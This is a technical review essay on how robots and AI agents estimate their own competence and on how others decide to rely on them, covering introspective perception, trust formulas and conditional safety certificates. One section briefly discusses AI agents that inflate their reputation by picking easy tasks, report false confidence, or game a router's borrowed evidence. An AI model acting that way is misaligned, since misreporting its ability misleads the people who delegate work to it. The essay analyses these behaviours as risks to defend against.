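With random deliveries, the extended system found the right features and reached nearly 100% level-optimality, while the original system improved by only a few percent. When both systems repeated a single delivery, the original's level-optimality stayed below 40% in the states it visited, more than 40% lower than the extended system's, and it used over 100 more feedback signals. But the extended system found no missing feature for crosswalks on that delivery, because the robot used only one crosswalk. A robot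 that works only at night would also struggle to discover that darkness matters.

The method can add only features that the robot's sensors or some other source already supply. A robot with a clock can discover that time of day matters, but if it can't detect dirt on its lens, refusals caused by dirt will keep looking random. The accompanying proof assumes that the human and the robot share a finite set of possible features. This is a strong assumption because the human can notice almost anything.

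The robot can also learn the wrong feature. If its night crossings all happen on unlit roads, the clock and a light sensor will predict its supervisor's refusals equally well. A robot that relied on the clock would ask for unnecessary help on lit streets at night, and might cross an unlit tunnel at noon without asking for help.

### Predicting errors from the sensor data

In introspective perception, engineers train a second model to predict, from the same images, where the first model will go wrong, so they don't need a list of conditions. Daftry and colleagues built an early example, a forest drone that changes position when its predicted risk gets too high. They labelled the training images by comparing the paths rated safe by the drone's single-camera system with those rated safe using a pair of stereo cameras. Predictions from the raw images were better than the vision system's own uncertainty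 estimates. Flying at 1.5 metres per second on a light tether, the drone covered an average of more than 1,000 metres before a pilot had to intervene.

In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) turn this into a general method that needs no human labels. The labels can come from a better sensor. If a few robots in a fleet carry expensive laser sensors, engineers can compare the laser and camera readings and record where the cameras were wrong. A slow but accurate program can also find these errors after the robot has finished driving.

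The other source is consistency over time. As a robot moves, its vision system tracks distinctive points in the images to estimate its motion and build a map. Later images improve the motion estimate, which the system can use to calculate where each point should have appeared in the earlier images. The second model learns which parts of an image tend to produce large gaps between the calculated and observed positions. During a drive, the robot gives less weight to points in those parts.

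Rabiee and Biswas tested this on over 7 km of campus driving, indoors and outdoors and in varied light. Introspection raised the mean distance between tracking failures from 357 to 621 metres and cut the error in estimated movement from 9.2% to 5.9%. The second model learned to treat reflections, glare, pedestrians and the robot's own moving shadow as unreliable, though nobody had listed these in advance. On KITTI, an easier public driving dataset, the average error was 0.77% with or without introspection, so the method seems to help mostly when conditions are bad.

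Introspection can also do harm. On two simulated drives with fast turns, the introspective version lost track more often than the original because it had discounted unreliable points on the asphalt and couldn't find enough others to replace them. The original kept tracking, although with large errors.

For a neural network that estimates depth, Rabiee and Biswas compared introspection with two ways of getting uncertainty from the network itself. An ensemble trains several copies of the network and measures how much they disagree. Dropout randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much its answers vary. The F1 score below balances missed failures against false alarms, and higher is better:

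| Method | F1, familiar city | F1, new neighbourhood | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 0.69 | 0.65 | 17 ms |
| Ensemble of three | 0.72 | 0.72 | 245 ms |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.67 | 245 ms |

Introspection was much faster, and it did best on another measure, which scores how well the predicted distribution of errors fits the actual errors. But the ensemble had a better F1 score than introspection in both places, and so did dropout in the new neighbourhood. An ensemble might be better for a robot with plenty of computing power.

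Rabiee and Biswas argue that a second network can help even when it sees the same dark image as the first, because its task is easier. Estimating the distance to a wall in a nearly black image may be impossible, but recognising that the image is nearly black is simple. This argument is convincing for darkness, as long as the training data include errors from dark places. It is less convincing for a hazard that causes the same error in both the camera and the sensor used to check it, because comparing them would then reveal no error. Engineers also have to retrain the second network whenever they change the first.

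### Routing around likely failures

A warning in front of an obstacle is useful, but a robot would often do better to take another route. Rabiee and colleagues built a planner that uses a map of places joined by links, where each link has a travel time and a probability of failure. Suppose a corridor with a shiny floor takes 60 seconds, but there is a 10% chance that the robot gets stuck and needs five minutes to recover. The expected time is 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 seconds. A carpeted corridor that takes 80 seconds with a 1% chance of the same failure has an expected time of 83 seconds, so the planner chooses the carpeted corridor.

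The planner gets its failure probabilities in two stages. First, introspective perception picks out the parts of the image where depth estimates are likely to be wrong. Two networks then predict whether those errors would make the robot fail, one using all the suspect patches together and the other using each patch alone. The planner accepts a warning only if both networks agree. The second stage matters because many perception errors are harmless, such as a misjudged distance to a wall that the robot isn't approaching.

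Each new look at a link updates its failure probability. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (odds from this look ÷ prior odds)

If the prior probability of failure is 1% and one look raises the estimate to 70%, a second look with the same result raises it to 99.8%. This calculation assumes that the two looks are independent, but two views of the same shiny floor mostly repeat the same evidence. The planner could therefore become nearly certain that a passable corridor is blocked. Counting every image of one bike rack as a separate failure also treats repeated evidence as independent.

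Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each link. They used a real robot in a small maze and on a whole floor of a building, and a simulated car in a city:

| Setting | Tasks completed, introspective planner | Tasks completed, failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Building floor | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Simulated city | 97 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

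The planner that counts failures has to fail in a place before it learns to avoid it, so introspection's advantage over it is greatest in new surroundings. The results on the real robot differ by only three and four tasks, so the simulation is the stronger evidence. In a separate simulated test, the model correctly predicted just over 70% of failures, and most of its mistakes involved hazards that looked very different from those in its training data.

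Rabiee and colleagues also trained a single network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as their two-stage method in the surroundings where it had trained, but much worse in new ones. Splitting the problem probably helps because robots make small depth errors constantly but rarely crash. The first stage can learn from thousands of small errors, so the second has much less to learn from the few crashes.

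### Overrides as evidence

The second stage still depends on people. Rabiee and colleagues used a human operator's interventions to identify failures, and treated the images from a fixed period before each intervention as possible causes of the failure. Competence-aware systems rely on people even more, because they count an override as evidence against the machine's competence and the lack of one as evidence for it.

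*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether people's corrections are this accurate. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm to a different place when they thought it was going wrong. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half. They told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was actually following fixed plans, so the researchers knew what the result of each trial would have been without a correction.

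People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and were more likely to give unnecessary ones to the better robot. The researchers had expected the opposite. They thought people would miss the better robot's errors because they trusted it, and would interrupt the worse one too much.

Fatigue might explain part of this, since the worse robot needed 48 corrections and the better one only 16. A 75% success rate is also low for a machine that anyone would consider leaving alone, so people might behave differently with one that fails once in a thousand runs. But if the pattern holds, overrides make good and bad machines look more alike than they are. For example:

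| Robot | Actual failures in 100 crossings | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 40 | 28, all necessary |
| Better | 2 | 10, of which 2 were necessary |

The worse robot fails 20 times as often as the better one, but people override it less than three times as often. With the costs from the road-crossing example, a 28% override rate gives supervised crossing an expected cost of 4.8. Asking for approval costs 5, so the robot would stop asking. If the supervisor had stopped all 40 failures, supervised crossing would have had an expected cost of 6, and the robot would have kept asking.

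The study also undermines the convergence theorem's assumption that feedback for a given situation doesn't change. If people judge the same movement differently depending on how well the robot has done before, their feedback will shift as the robot improves. Their feedback may eventually settle, as Basich and colleagues argue, but it can settle on a biased rate, and more feedback of the same kind would then only increase the robot's confidence in that rate.

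Another problem with refusals is that nobody finds out what would have happened, just as when an operator bans a machine from night driving. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the robot can't cross at night may therefore never change her mind. Labels from a second sensor avoid this bias, but they cover only what the robot saw.

Engineers can check some overrides afterwards by simulating what the robot was about to do, much as Wang and colleagues could compare each correction with a known plan. Engineers would also need to check a sample of uninterrupted runs, because the study suggests that a lack of overrides is least reliable as a sign of good performance with the worst machines.

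## When should another agent rely on the machine?

Before handing a job to a machine, a person or program needs to consider how reliable the machine is, how valuable success would be, how much harm failure would do, and what else could do the job. In *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024), an agent first judges how trustworthy a teammate is for the task, then weighs the risk and decides whether to rely on them. The paper is about machines that trust people, but the same two steps work for any truster and trustee.

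### The reliance threshold

Suppose success is worth *V*, failure costs *L*, and the best alternative is worth *A*. If the machine succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *A* when:

*p* > (*A* + *L*) ÷ (*V* + *L*)

For example, a dispatch program has to choose between a delivery robot and a human courier. A successful robot delivery earns 10 units, an accident costs 100, and the courier earns 5 after wages. The program should send the robot only if its chance of success is above 105/110, or 0.955. If the robot has the day and night record from earlier (98 successes in 100 runs by day, 4 in 5 at night), the choice depends on which estimate the program uses:

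| Record | Estimated success | Expected value of sending the robot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.971 | 6.8 | Robot |
| Pooled | 0.963 | 5.9 | Robot |
| Night | 0.714 | −21.4 | Courier |

A program that has only the pooled record will send the robot out at night because it calculates that the robot will earn about 1 unit more than the courier would. If the night estimate is right, the robot will earn about 26 units less.

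The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If an accident causes a loss of only 10, the robot needs a success rate of 0.75. If the loss is 1,000, it needs 0.995, which is higher than even its daytime record. Conditions can also change both the stakes and the success rate. Darkness might make the robot more likely to hit someone and make the injury worse if help takes longer to arrive, so the program needs separate values of *L* and *p* for night.

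A worse alternative lowers the threshold. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that in a rescue we might trust someone to carry a victim even if we wouldn't trust that person to do it when there was more time. Suppose the parcel is urgent medicine and no courier is available, so the only alternative is not to send it, which has a value *A* of −50. The threshold then falls to 0.45, and the program should send the robot even at night.

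*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the context. The formula is one way to set that threshold. It also explains how two delegators can agree on every number in an agent's record and still make opposite choices.

### Uncertainty and trials

For a single delivery, whether the 0.714 comes from 5 runs or 5,000 makes no difference as long as gains and losses simply add up, because the expected value depends only on the mean. Uncertainty matters more when one estimate governs many decisions. If a firm sends out 1,000 robots because of a few lucky runs, its estimate will be wrong for all of them, and the losses won't average out. Uncertainty also matters when a program picks the best of many agents, because the agent with the highest estimate has often just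 been lucky.

Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, handles this by subtracting a penalty from the mean:

score = mean − 0.5 × standard deviation

With a uniform prior, a robot needs 21 runs without a failure for its posterior mean to exceed 0.955, and 31 for its score to exceed the same threshold. The penalty seems sensible for a fleet but too cautious for a single parcel.

Uncertainty also creates a reason to test the machine, but a trial has value only if its result could change a later decision. Suppose the engineers think that every robot of this type is either good at night (99% success) or bad (70%), and that the two are equally likely before testing. Using a good robot instead of the courier gains 3.9 units per delivery, while using a bad one loses 28. After four successes and one failure, the chance that this robot is good falls from 50% to about 12%, because good robots rarely fail.

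The dispatcher could run up to 20 supervised deliveries at night, stop at the first failure, and rely on the robot only if all 20 succeed. A bad robot will usually fail within the first few runs, so the dispatcher can expect to need only about 5. If each supervised run loses 4 units compared with using the courier, the expected loss is about 20 units. The robot has roughly a 10% chance of passing, and if it does, it is almost certainly good. Averaged over all the outcomes, the plan gains about 0.36 units for each later night delivery, so it is worth doing if there will be more than about 60 of them.

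Supervision keeps the loss from the trial small. Sending the robot out alone would mean a loss of about 24 units on the first run, six times as much, because it would probably be a bad robot and nobody would be there to stop it.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who either does a task herself or pays an AI agent to do it, and who sees how the agent performs only if she delegates. Qiao's penalty would make her less likely to delegate to an agent she knows little about, and so less likely to learn how well it performs.

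This is also a problem for Qiao's theoretical argument. Qiao claims that with separate records for each context, the total loss from bad choices grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks. The proof takes its bound from methods that deliberately try uncertain options. The bound doesn't carry over to a rule that avoids them, because such a rule can permanently reject a good agent after a few unlucky results. In Qiao's simulation of a context where the specialists had no record, the penalty prevented every bad choice, while a standard method that explores made bad choices in 4.5% of cases. But caution was bound to look good there, because Qiao had set the specialists' success rate at 35% and the generalist's at 40%.

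### A context without a record

The dispatcher had five night runs to judge from. If it had none, it could use the method of Cerutti and colleagues, which combines an opinion *T*, based on the past record, with an opinion *C* about whether that record applies now. The "Required result" column below shows three of their four requirements, and the fourth is the cap on belief.

The existing operators of subjective logic fail because each was built for a different job. Here is what two of them do with a record of *T* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where the numbers are belief, disbelief and uncertainty:

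| Context opinion *C* | Required result | Fusion | Discounting, record first | Discounting, context first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the record applies | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| (0, 1, 0), it doesn't apply | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1), no idea | (0, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Fusion merges two opinions about the same question, so an analyst who is certain that the record applies would become certain that the sensor is right, which doesn't follow. Discounting is for passing on someone else's report. Cerutti and colleagues credit it with meeting two of the four requirements. Of the other ten operators, five meet one and five meet none. Their count for discounting matches the version with the record first. With the context first, discounting misses only the requirement about disbelief,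 so the gap they had to fill was smaller than their comparison suggests.

Every opinion is a point in a triangle whose corners are pure belief, pure disbelief and pure uncertainty. Their new operator draws a smaller triangle inside it, with *T* in place of the belief corner, and moves *C* to the corresponding position in the smaller triangle. If *C* is pure belief, the result is *T* itself. As confidence in the context falls, the result moves away from *T* towards disbelief or uncertainty. Their definition implies that the final belief is always the belief in *T* multiplied by the belief in *C*.

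Cerutti and colleagues describe their sandstorm example only in words, but we can add numbers. Suppose the sensor's record gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A sandstorm has just passed, and the analyst's opinion that the record still applies is (0.1, 0.9, 0). The two best candidates give:

| Operator | Result | Implied chance that the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| New operator | (0.08, 0.91, 0.01) | 8.5% |
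| Discounting, context first | (0.08, 0.01, 0.91) | 53.5% |

The belief is the same, but the values for disbelief and uncertainty are swapped. The new operator leads the analyst to conclude that the reading is probably wrong, whereas discounting leaves her not knowing whether it is.

Whether discounting or the new operator is better depends on how sand makes the sensor fail. If the sensor reports whether a weapon is present, and it is wrong 91.5% of the time after a storm, she could do well by believing the opposite of its reports. But a clogged sensor is more likely to give readings unrelated to the weapon, which would be right about half the time if weapons are present in half the areas. Discounting then gives the closer answer. The new operator makes more sense for a delivery robot, because a robot that can't cope with the conditions fails to deliver.

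A follow-up paper, *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013), applies the same geometry to reports from other agents and drops the requirement about disbelief. It compares a family of new operators with the standard ones in an experiment with known ground truth. The new operators' implied probabilities were about as accurate as the standard ones', and significantly better in one case. Their full opinions were usually closer to the truth. The reliance threshold uses only the implied probability, so a dispatcher would seldom gain much by switching to the new operators.

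### Can the context raise trust?

Cerutti and colleagues' cautious cap on belief undervalues a machine in good conditions, as it did the pedestrian detector by day. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99% of runs by day and 70% at night, with half its runs in each. Its pooled success rate of 84.5% is below the dispatcher's reliance threshold, so the dispatcher never uses it and gives up 3.9 units on every daytime delivery.

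The caution is easier to defend when the dispatcher isn't sure that conditions are good. Sending the robot in bad conditions loses 28 units, about seven times the gain from sending it in good ones, so the dispatcher should raise its trust only if it is at least 88% sure that conditions are good. This justifies requiring strong evidence, but under Cerutti and colleagues' rule, the dispatcher can't raise its trust even when it is certain.

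The rule can also make an unreliable machine look better than its record, because it limits belief, while the decision depends on the implied probability, which is belief plus half the uncertainty. Suppose a machine has succeeded in only 10 of 40 runs, for an estimate of 26%. In a context about which nobody knows anything, the rule requires pure uncertainty, which implies a 50% chance of success. The estimate nearly doubles, although the only evidence about the machine is bad. This could change the decision for an agent with a low threshold, like the dispatcher with the urgent medicine. Replacing the half with a lower default would fix the problem, but Cerutti and colleagues keep it at a half throughout.

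### Second-hand reports

An agent can also fill a gap in the record by asking someone who has used the machine. FIRE and TRAVOS, two trust models from 2006, combine an agent's own experience with reports from witnesses. According to Cerutti and colleagues, an agent using TRAVOS calculates its confidence that its estimate is within an acceptable error, and looks for witnesses if that confidence is below a set minimum.

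This works well if the record is for the right context. With an acceptable error of 0.1, the five night runs give only about 43% confidence, so the dispatcher would ask others. If it kept only the pooled record of 105 runs, its confidence would be over 99% and it would ask nobody, even on the robot's first night run. This kind of confidence depends on the number of runs and, as Cerutti and colleagues point out, doesn't take the context into account.

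The witness may also have seen different conditions. Suppose another depot honestly reports that the same type of robot succeeded in 196 of 200 runs, but doesn't mention that all the runs were by day. If our dispatcher adds these runs to its own night record, the total is 200 successes in 205 runs and the estimate is 0.971. That is above the threshold, so the dispatcher sends the robot out at night.

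The standard formula for discounting a witness's report doesn't correct for a mismatch in conditions. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives this formula, which multiplies the witness's belief by the listener's trust in the witness and turns any distrust into uncertainty. That is right for a liar, whose report gives no information about the robot. But the other depot is honest, so the formula leaves its report unchanged. The dispatcher needs a separate discount for the mismatch, and it can't apply one without knowing what the conditions were.

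Agents should share their counts of outcomes in each condition. A verdict such as "we rely on it at night" is much less useful, because it depends on how much the agent giving it would lose in an accident. A depot that loses only 10 units in an accident would rely on a robot that succeeds 76% of the time. If it lost 100 units, it would need a success rate above 95%.

An agent can also report how likely it is to succeed. In *The Confidence Game*, the agent privately knows whether its chance of success on the current task is high or low, and reports a confidence level that may be false. The user keeps separate beliefs about the agent's honesty and its ability. This distinction matters because an honest agent can be very useful even if its average success rate is mediocre. If it succeeds at 99% of some tasks and 70% of others, and always reports which kind it is facing, the user can give it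 the first kind and keep the second. An equally able agent that always claims 99% is much less useful, since the user has to judge every task by the agent's average.

### Delegation among AI agents

Programs built on language models now hand tasks to each other, but according to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most of these systems keep no lasting memory of how other agents performed. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping such records as context-specific "reputation cards" for agents that write, review and audit software. *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that activates agent roles based partly on the underlying model's estimated competence on the current query.

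Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They propose, but haven't tested, replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific context, such as translating legal documents. This would stop success on easy tasks from counting as evidence of reliability on hard ones only if the contexts were narrow enough, since an agent could still pick the easiest legal documents.

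In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) measured how much task-specific records help in choosing an agent. They used published results from 14 agents that had attempted the same 168 tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for things like payments, music and phone calls. Using the agent with the best overall average for every task gave a mean score of 0.743. Using the best agent for each app raised the mean to 0.784 and the share of tasks fully solved from 48.8% to 54.2%. With perfect knowledge of which agent would do best on each task, the mean would have been 0.933, so per-app records captured only about a fifth of the possible gain.

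Even that gain may be partly an illusion. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app and scored it on the same tasks, so the result could never be negative. If the agents had no specialities at all, some would still have got lucky in particular apps, and choosing them afterwards would look like an improvement. Luck of this kind matters more when there are fewer tasks per app. Their five sets of tasks show roughly that pattern:

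| Tasks | Runs per agent and app | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 3 only | 9 | 0.059 |
| Difficulty 1 only | 11.4 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 only | 12 | 0.089 |
| All 168 normal tasks | 24 | 0.041 |
| Separate, harder set | 47.5 | 0.010 |

Xia and Wang suggest instead that the gain shrinks when agents that are good at one app tend to be good at the others. This explanation also fits all but one or two details of the five sets. Choosing the agents on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half would show how much of the gain is real, without any new runs. The agents used older models like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so current agents might differ from each other more or less than these did.

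Even the best agent may fail too often to be worth relying on. The best agent for each app solved 54% of tasks on average. If the alternative is to do nothing, and doing nothing has a value of zero, relying on such an agent is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure is less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a success. That might be true for managing a playlist, but probably not for making a payment.

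When an agent has few runs in an app, Xia and Wang's method borrows evidence from related apps. They show that an attacker can exploit this. An agent with a perfect record in a simple note-taking app and no record with phone tasks gets this estimate for phone tasks after *B* note-taking runs, each with a weight of 0.1:

(0.1 × *B* × 1) ÷ (0.1 × *B*) = 1

The number of runs and the weight both cancel out, so one easy success is enough for a perfect score. In the test, the attacker took over the phone tasks, and the shortfall from the best possible choice rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

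They found that limiting the attacker's runs or capping the borrowed evidence did not work. The only defense that worked was refusing to borrow evidence for agents with no direct record. Even then, an attacker that deliberately failed one phone task could take over again after 64 easy successes.

But the attack is this easy only because their formula has no prior. With the two imaginary trials of a uniform prior, one borrowed success would raise the estimate from 0.5 to just 0.52. The prior would also make a cap effective. If borrowed evidence counted for at most ten trials, the estimate could never exceed 0.917, below the dispatcher's threshold of 0.955. An attacker could still outscore honest agents that have mediocre records, so a router that always picks the highest estimate would remain vulnerable.

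Qiao tested separate records on real software problems. The test used 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite and two agents, one built for quick local edits and the other for work across a whole codebase. A simple text filter labelled each issue as isolated or chained, where a chained issue involves dependent changes in several places. The table shows the share of issues that the pair resolved:

| Records | All issues | Isolated | Chained |
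|---|---|---|---|
| One per skill | 22.3% | 32.1% | 8.4% |
| Separate for isolated and chained | 26.5% | 32.8% | 18.2% |
| Separate, with the uncertainty penalty | 31.4% | 33.5% | 24.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came from chained issues. With one record per skill, the quick editor got chained issues it couldn't handle because it had done well on isolated ones. This is the same mistake as sending a robot out at night because it worked well during the day.

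The result is plausible, but the numbers need checking. With the stated mix of about 185 isolated and 115 chained issues, the overall improvement should be about 7 percentage points rather than 9. Qiao also reports an improvement from 38.1% to 44.2% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Given Qiao's task counts, the agents would have to solve 125% of the medium-difficulty tasks to reach that total, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

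Separate records also depend on recognising the context correctly. Qiao's filter labelled 85% of a sample of issues correctly. When Qiao made the labels less accurate, the share of resolved issues fell to 29.5% at 70% accuracy and 21.8% at 50%. At 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels, the pair did slightly worse than with a single record.

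## How can machines state conditional guarantees to each other?

Two machines that meet for the first time have no shared record of past results to help them decide how far to rely on each other. This happens on farms, where a baler from one manufacturer can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) reports that the products then on sale worked only for fixed pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together. Covering every pairing of 20 tractors and 50 implements would take 1,000 analyses, and adding a sensor from another company would multiply the number again.

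Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, proposed Conditional Safety Certificates, or ConSerts, in *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010). Experts examine each machine separately before anyone uses it, and approve guarantees that hold only under stated conditions. The machines then check those conditions themselves when they meet. In 2013 Schneider and Trapp explained how to turn the certificates into models that machines can evaluate while running.

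### Guarantees, demands and evidence

A ConSert has three parts:

- **Guarantees** are safety properties that the machine offers to others, such as a limit on the error in its reported speed.
- **Demands** are the guarantees that it needs from other machines.
- **Runtime evidence** is anything that the machine can establish as true or false during operation, such as whether a sensor is healthy. A person can also supply it, for example by approving an installation.

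A logical formula links each guarantee to the demands and evidence it depends on. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* (2022), an introduction to the method, the formulas use only "and" and "or". Because there is no "not", losing a piece of evidence can remove a guarantee but cannot create one. The institute's software treats an unknown value as false. If several guarantees hold at once, the machine offers the best one.

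When someone connects the machines, they compare certificates to check whether the guarantees could ever satisfy the demands. If so, they keep checking during operation whether the guarantees hold now. The evaluation starts with machines that demand nothing from others and works up to the one that runs the joint task. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) makes that last machine responsible for the safety of the whole group, because a group of safe machines isn't automatically safe.

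Context can change what a task requires as well as what a machine can do. A tractor that moves off by itself is more likely to hit someone near houses than in a remote field, so the baler's safety requirement for the tractor is stricter there. If a tractor meets only the weaker requirement, the baler could offer full automation in remote fields and a restricted mode elsewhere, perhaps without automated steering.

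### Two trucks in a platoon

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, apply the method to an automated truck that follows a human-driven one closely to save fuel. The danger is that the gap becomes too small for the follower to stop in time. They take the safe gap from a published model of safe driving:

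safe gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*c*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *ρ* its reaction time, *a* the most it could accelerate during that time, and *b* the weakest braking it can count on. The leader's speed is *u*, and *c* is the hardest it could brake. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last subtracts the leader's. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

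For each quantity, engineers can either assume the worst case or measure the value on the road. Reich and colleagues assume that the leader could brake at up to 9.81 m/s², but have it measure its speed and send it to the follower. An error is dangerous if the leader is slower than it reports, because it can then stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects. The two certificates are:

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
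|---|---|---|
| Leader | Speed error of at most 2 km/h | Wheel-speed measurement and engine-based estimate both healthy |
| Leader | Speed error of at most 4 km/h | Engine-based estimate healthy |
| Leader | No safe speed data | None |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a small gap | Leader's error at most 2 km/h, radio delay below 300 ms, own speed measurement healthy |
| Follower | Safe platooning with a larger gap | Leader's error at most 4 km/h, radio delay below 300 ms, own speed measurement healthy |
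| Follower | No safe platooning | None |

Suppose everything works at first, so the trucks drive with the small gap. Then the leader's stability control and wheel-speed measurement both fail. The leader withdraws its 2 km/h guarantee and offers 4 km/h, so the follower drops back a little and the platoon continues. If the radio delay then rises above 300 milliseconds, the follower ends the platoon, whatever the leader guarantees. The follower has the final responsibility because only it can make the platoon safe if the radio link breaks.

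Reich and colleagues don't calculate the gaps, but the formula gives the changes. At 80 km/h, allowing for an error of 2 km/h adds about 1.2 metres, and allowing for 4 km/h adds about 2.5. The sensor failure therefore lengthens the gap by little more than a metre, which is much better than giving up the platoon. The gap would shrink by far more, about 10 metres, if the leader could guarantee that it never brakes harder than 7 m/s².

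### The larger safety system

A ConSert contains only the conclusions of a safety argument. The full argument belongs in a Digital Dependability Identity (DDI), a machine-readable file that engineers create during design and maintain for as long as the machine is in use. For the trucks, it includes the analysis of hazards, the possible causes of failure and the evidence that each safety measure works. Engineers then derive a much smaller version for use on the road, in this example the ConSerts, which keeps only what the trucks need to check their guarantees.

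Schneider and colleagues' 2024 paper places ConSerts within a broader scheme called dynamic risk management. One part of the scheme, dynamic capability assessment, estimates what the machine can currently do safely, and ConSerts are one way to make this estimate. Another part, dynamic risk assessment, estimates how dangerous the current situation is. A controller uses both estimates to set limits such as speed or distance. For example, fog might reduce a truck's capability and so require a larger following distance, while an empty road might make that loss of capability less dangerous.

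### A detection range that changes with the light

Suppose a car shares its pedestrian detections with a shuttle driving beside it. The car guarantees a detection range of 80 metres in daylight, 30 metres at night if a roadside sensor supplies data, and nothing otherwise.

The shuttle has poor sensors, so it must be able to stop within the car's guaranteed range. It takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 72 metres to stop from 80 km/h and 28 metres from 45 km/h. Its own certificate allows 80 km/h if the car guarantees at least 80 metres and 45 km/h if the car guarantees at least 30, and otherwise requires the shuttle to stop.

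| Situation | Car's guarantee | Shuttle's response |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, roadside sensor working | 80 metres | Drives at up to 80 km/h |
| Daylight, roadside sensor fails | 80 metres | No change |
| Light fades, roadside sensor working | 30 metres | Slows to 45 km/h |
| Night, roadside sensor fails | None | Stops |

It is better to offer the 30-metre guarantee in any light when the roadside data are available, as long as the engineers have shown that it holds at dusk too. If the guarantee depended on evidence that it is night, the light sensor might be unable to confirm either day or night at dusk, and the car would lose both guarantees.

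The shuttle also needs time to respond. When the guarantee falls from 80 to 30 metres, the shuttle may still be driving at 80 km/h, and it needs about 3 seconds and 56 metres to slow to 45 km/h. The car should therefore withdraw the 80-metre guarantee while its camera can still see that far. This is easy at dusk because the light fades slowly, but at a tunnel the car would need a map or some other advance warning.

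The roadside sensor can fail without warning. At 45 km/h, the shuttle can stop with less than 2 metres to spare. Fraunhofer IESE's software takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that one bad reading doesn't cause an unnecessary stop. If it uses three readings, taken at ten per second, the software could take 0.2 seconds to detect the failure. The shuttle would travel another 2.5 metres in that time, so it would need almost 31 metres to stop, which is too far. Lowering its limit to 44 km/h would be just enough to fix this.

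The institute's robot demonstrator includes this delay in the guarantee. A laser scanner watches for people approaching a robot arm and guarantees a minimum time before anyone can reach the arm. The calculation assumes that people move at 1.6 metres per second, and subtracts the scanner's delay and measurement errors. If 0.8 metres remain, the scanner can guarantee half a second. The robot may then run only at speeds from which it can stop in half a second.

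### Certificates and learned reputations

A certificate is useful at the first meeting and can reflect a fault immediately. Suppose the delivery robot with 98 successes in 100 daytime runs loses a sensor and fails on its next run. Its estimated success rate falls only from 0.971 to 0.961, whereas a guarantee that required the sensor would have lapsed before the run. But a guarantee either holds or doesn't, so it can't provide the probability of success that a dispatcher needs for its reliance threshold. A reputation provides that probability and also reflects failures whose causes nobody listed, like the false detections at the bike rack in Milton Keynes.

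ConSerts and reputations also depend on different people. Safety experts or an authorised body vouch for a ConSert after checking the safety argument by hand, while a reputation depends on people who have used the machine. The experts can examine a design before it has any users, but any mistake they make affects every machine of that type. Users see how the machine performs in practice, but perhaps only in easy conditions. Schneider and colleagues (2015) would let a DDI state how far to trust both the issuer and the promised service in operation, but they don't explain how to calculate either.

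New results can correct a reputation as it gradually goes out of date. A certificate accounts for the changes it lists, but a software update can undermine the safety argument while the formula still gives the same answer. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) proposes re-evaluating the whole argument periodically during operation and recertifying it whenever the models behind it change. This helps only if someone keeps those models accurate.

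It seems best to use both. An operator could record every time the car fails to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres while the 30-metre guarantee is in force. One confirmed failure would show that the guarantee was wrong, but even a long record without failures couldn't show that it always holds.

### Tests so far

*Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) reports a feasibility study in an agricultural industry project. Two years later, Schneider and colleagues still said ConSerts were not mature enough. The platoon example comes from an industrial case study, but Reich and colleagues present a design without driving results.

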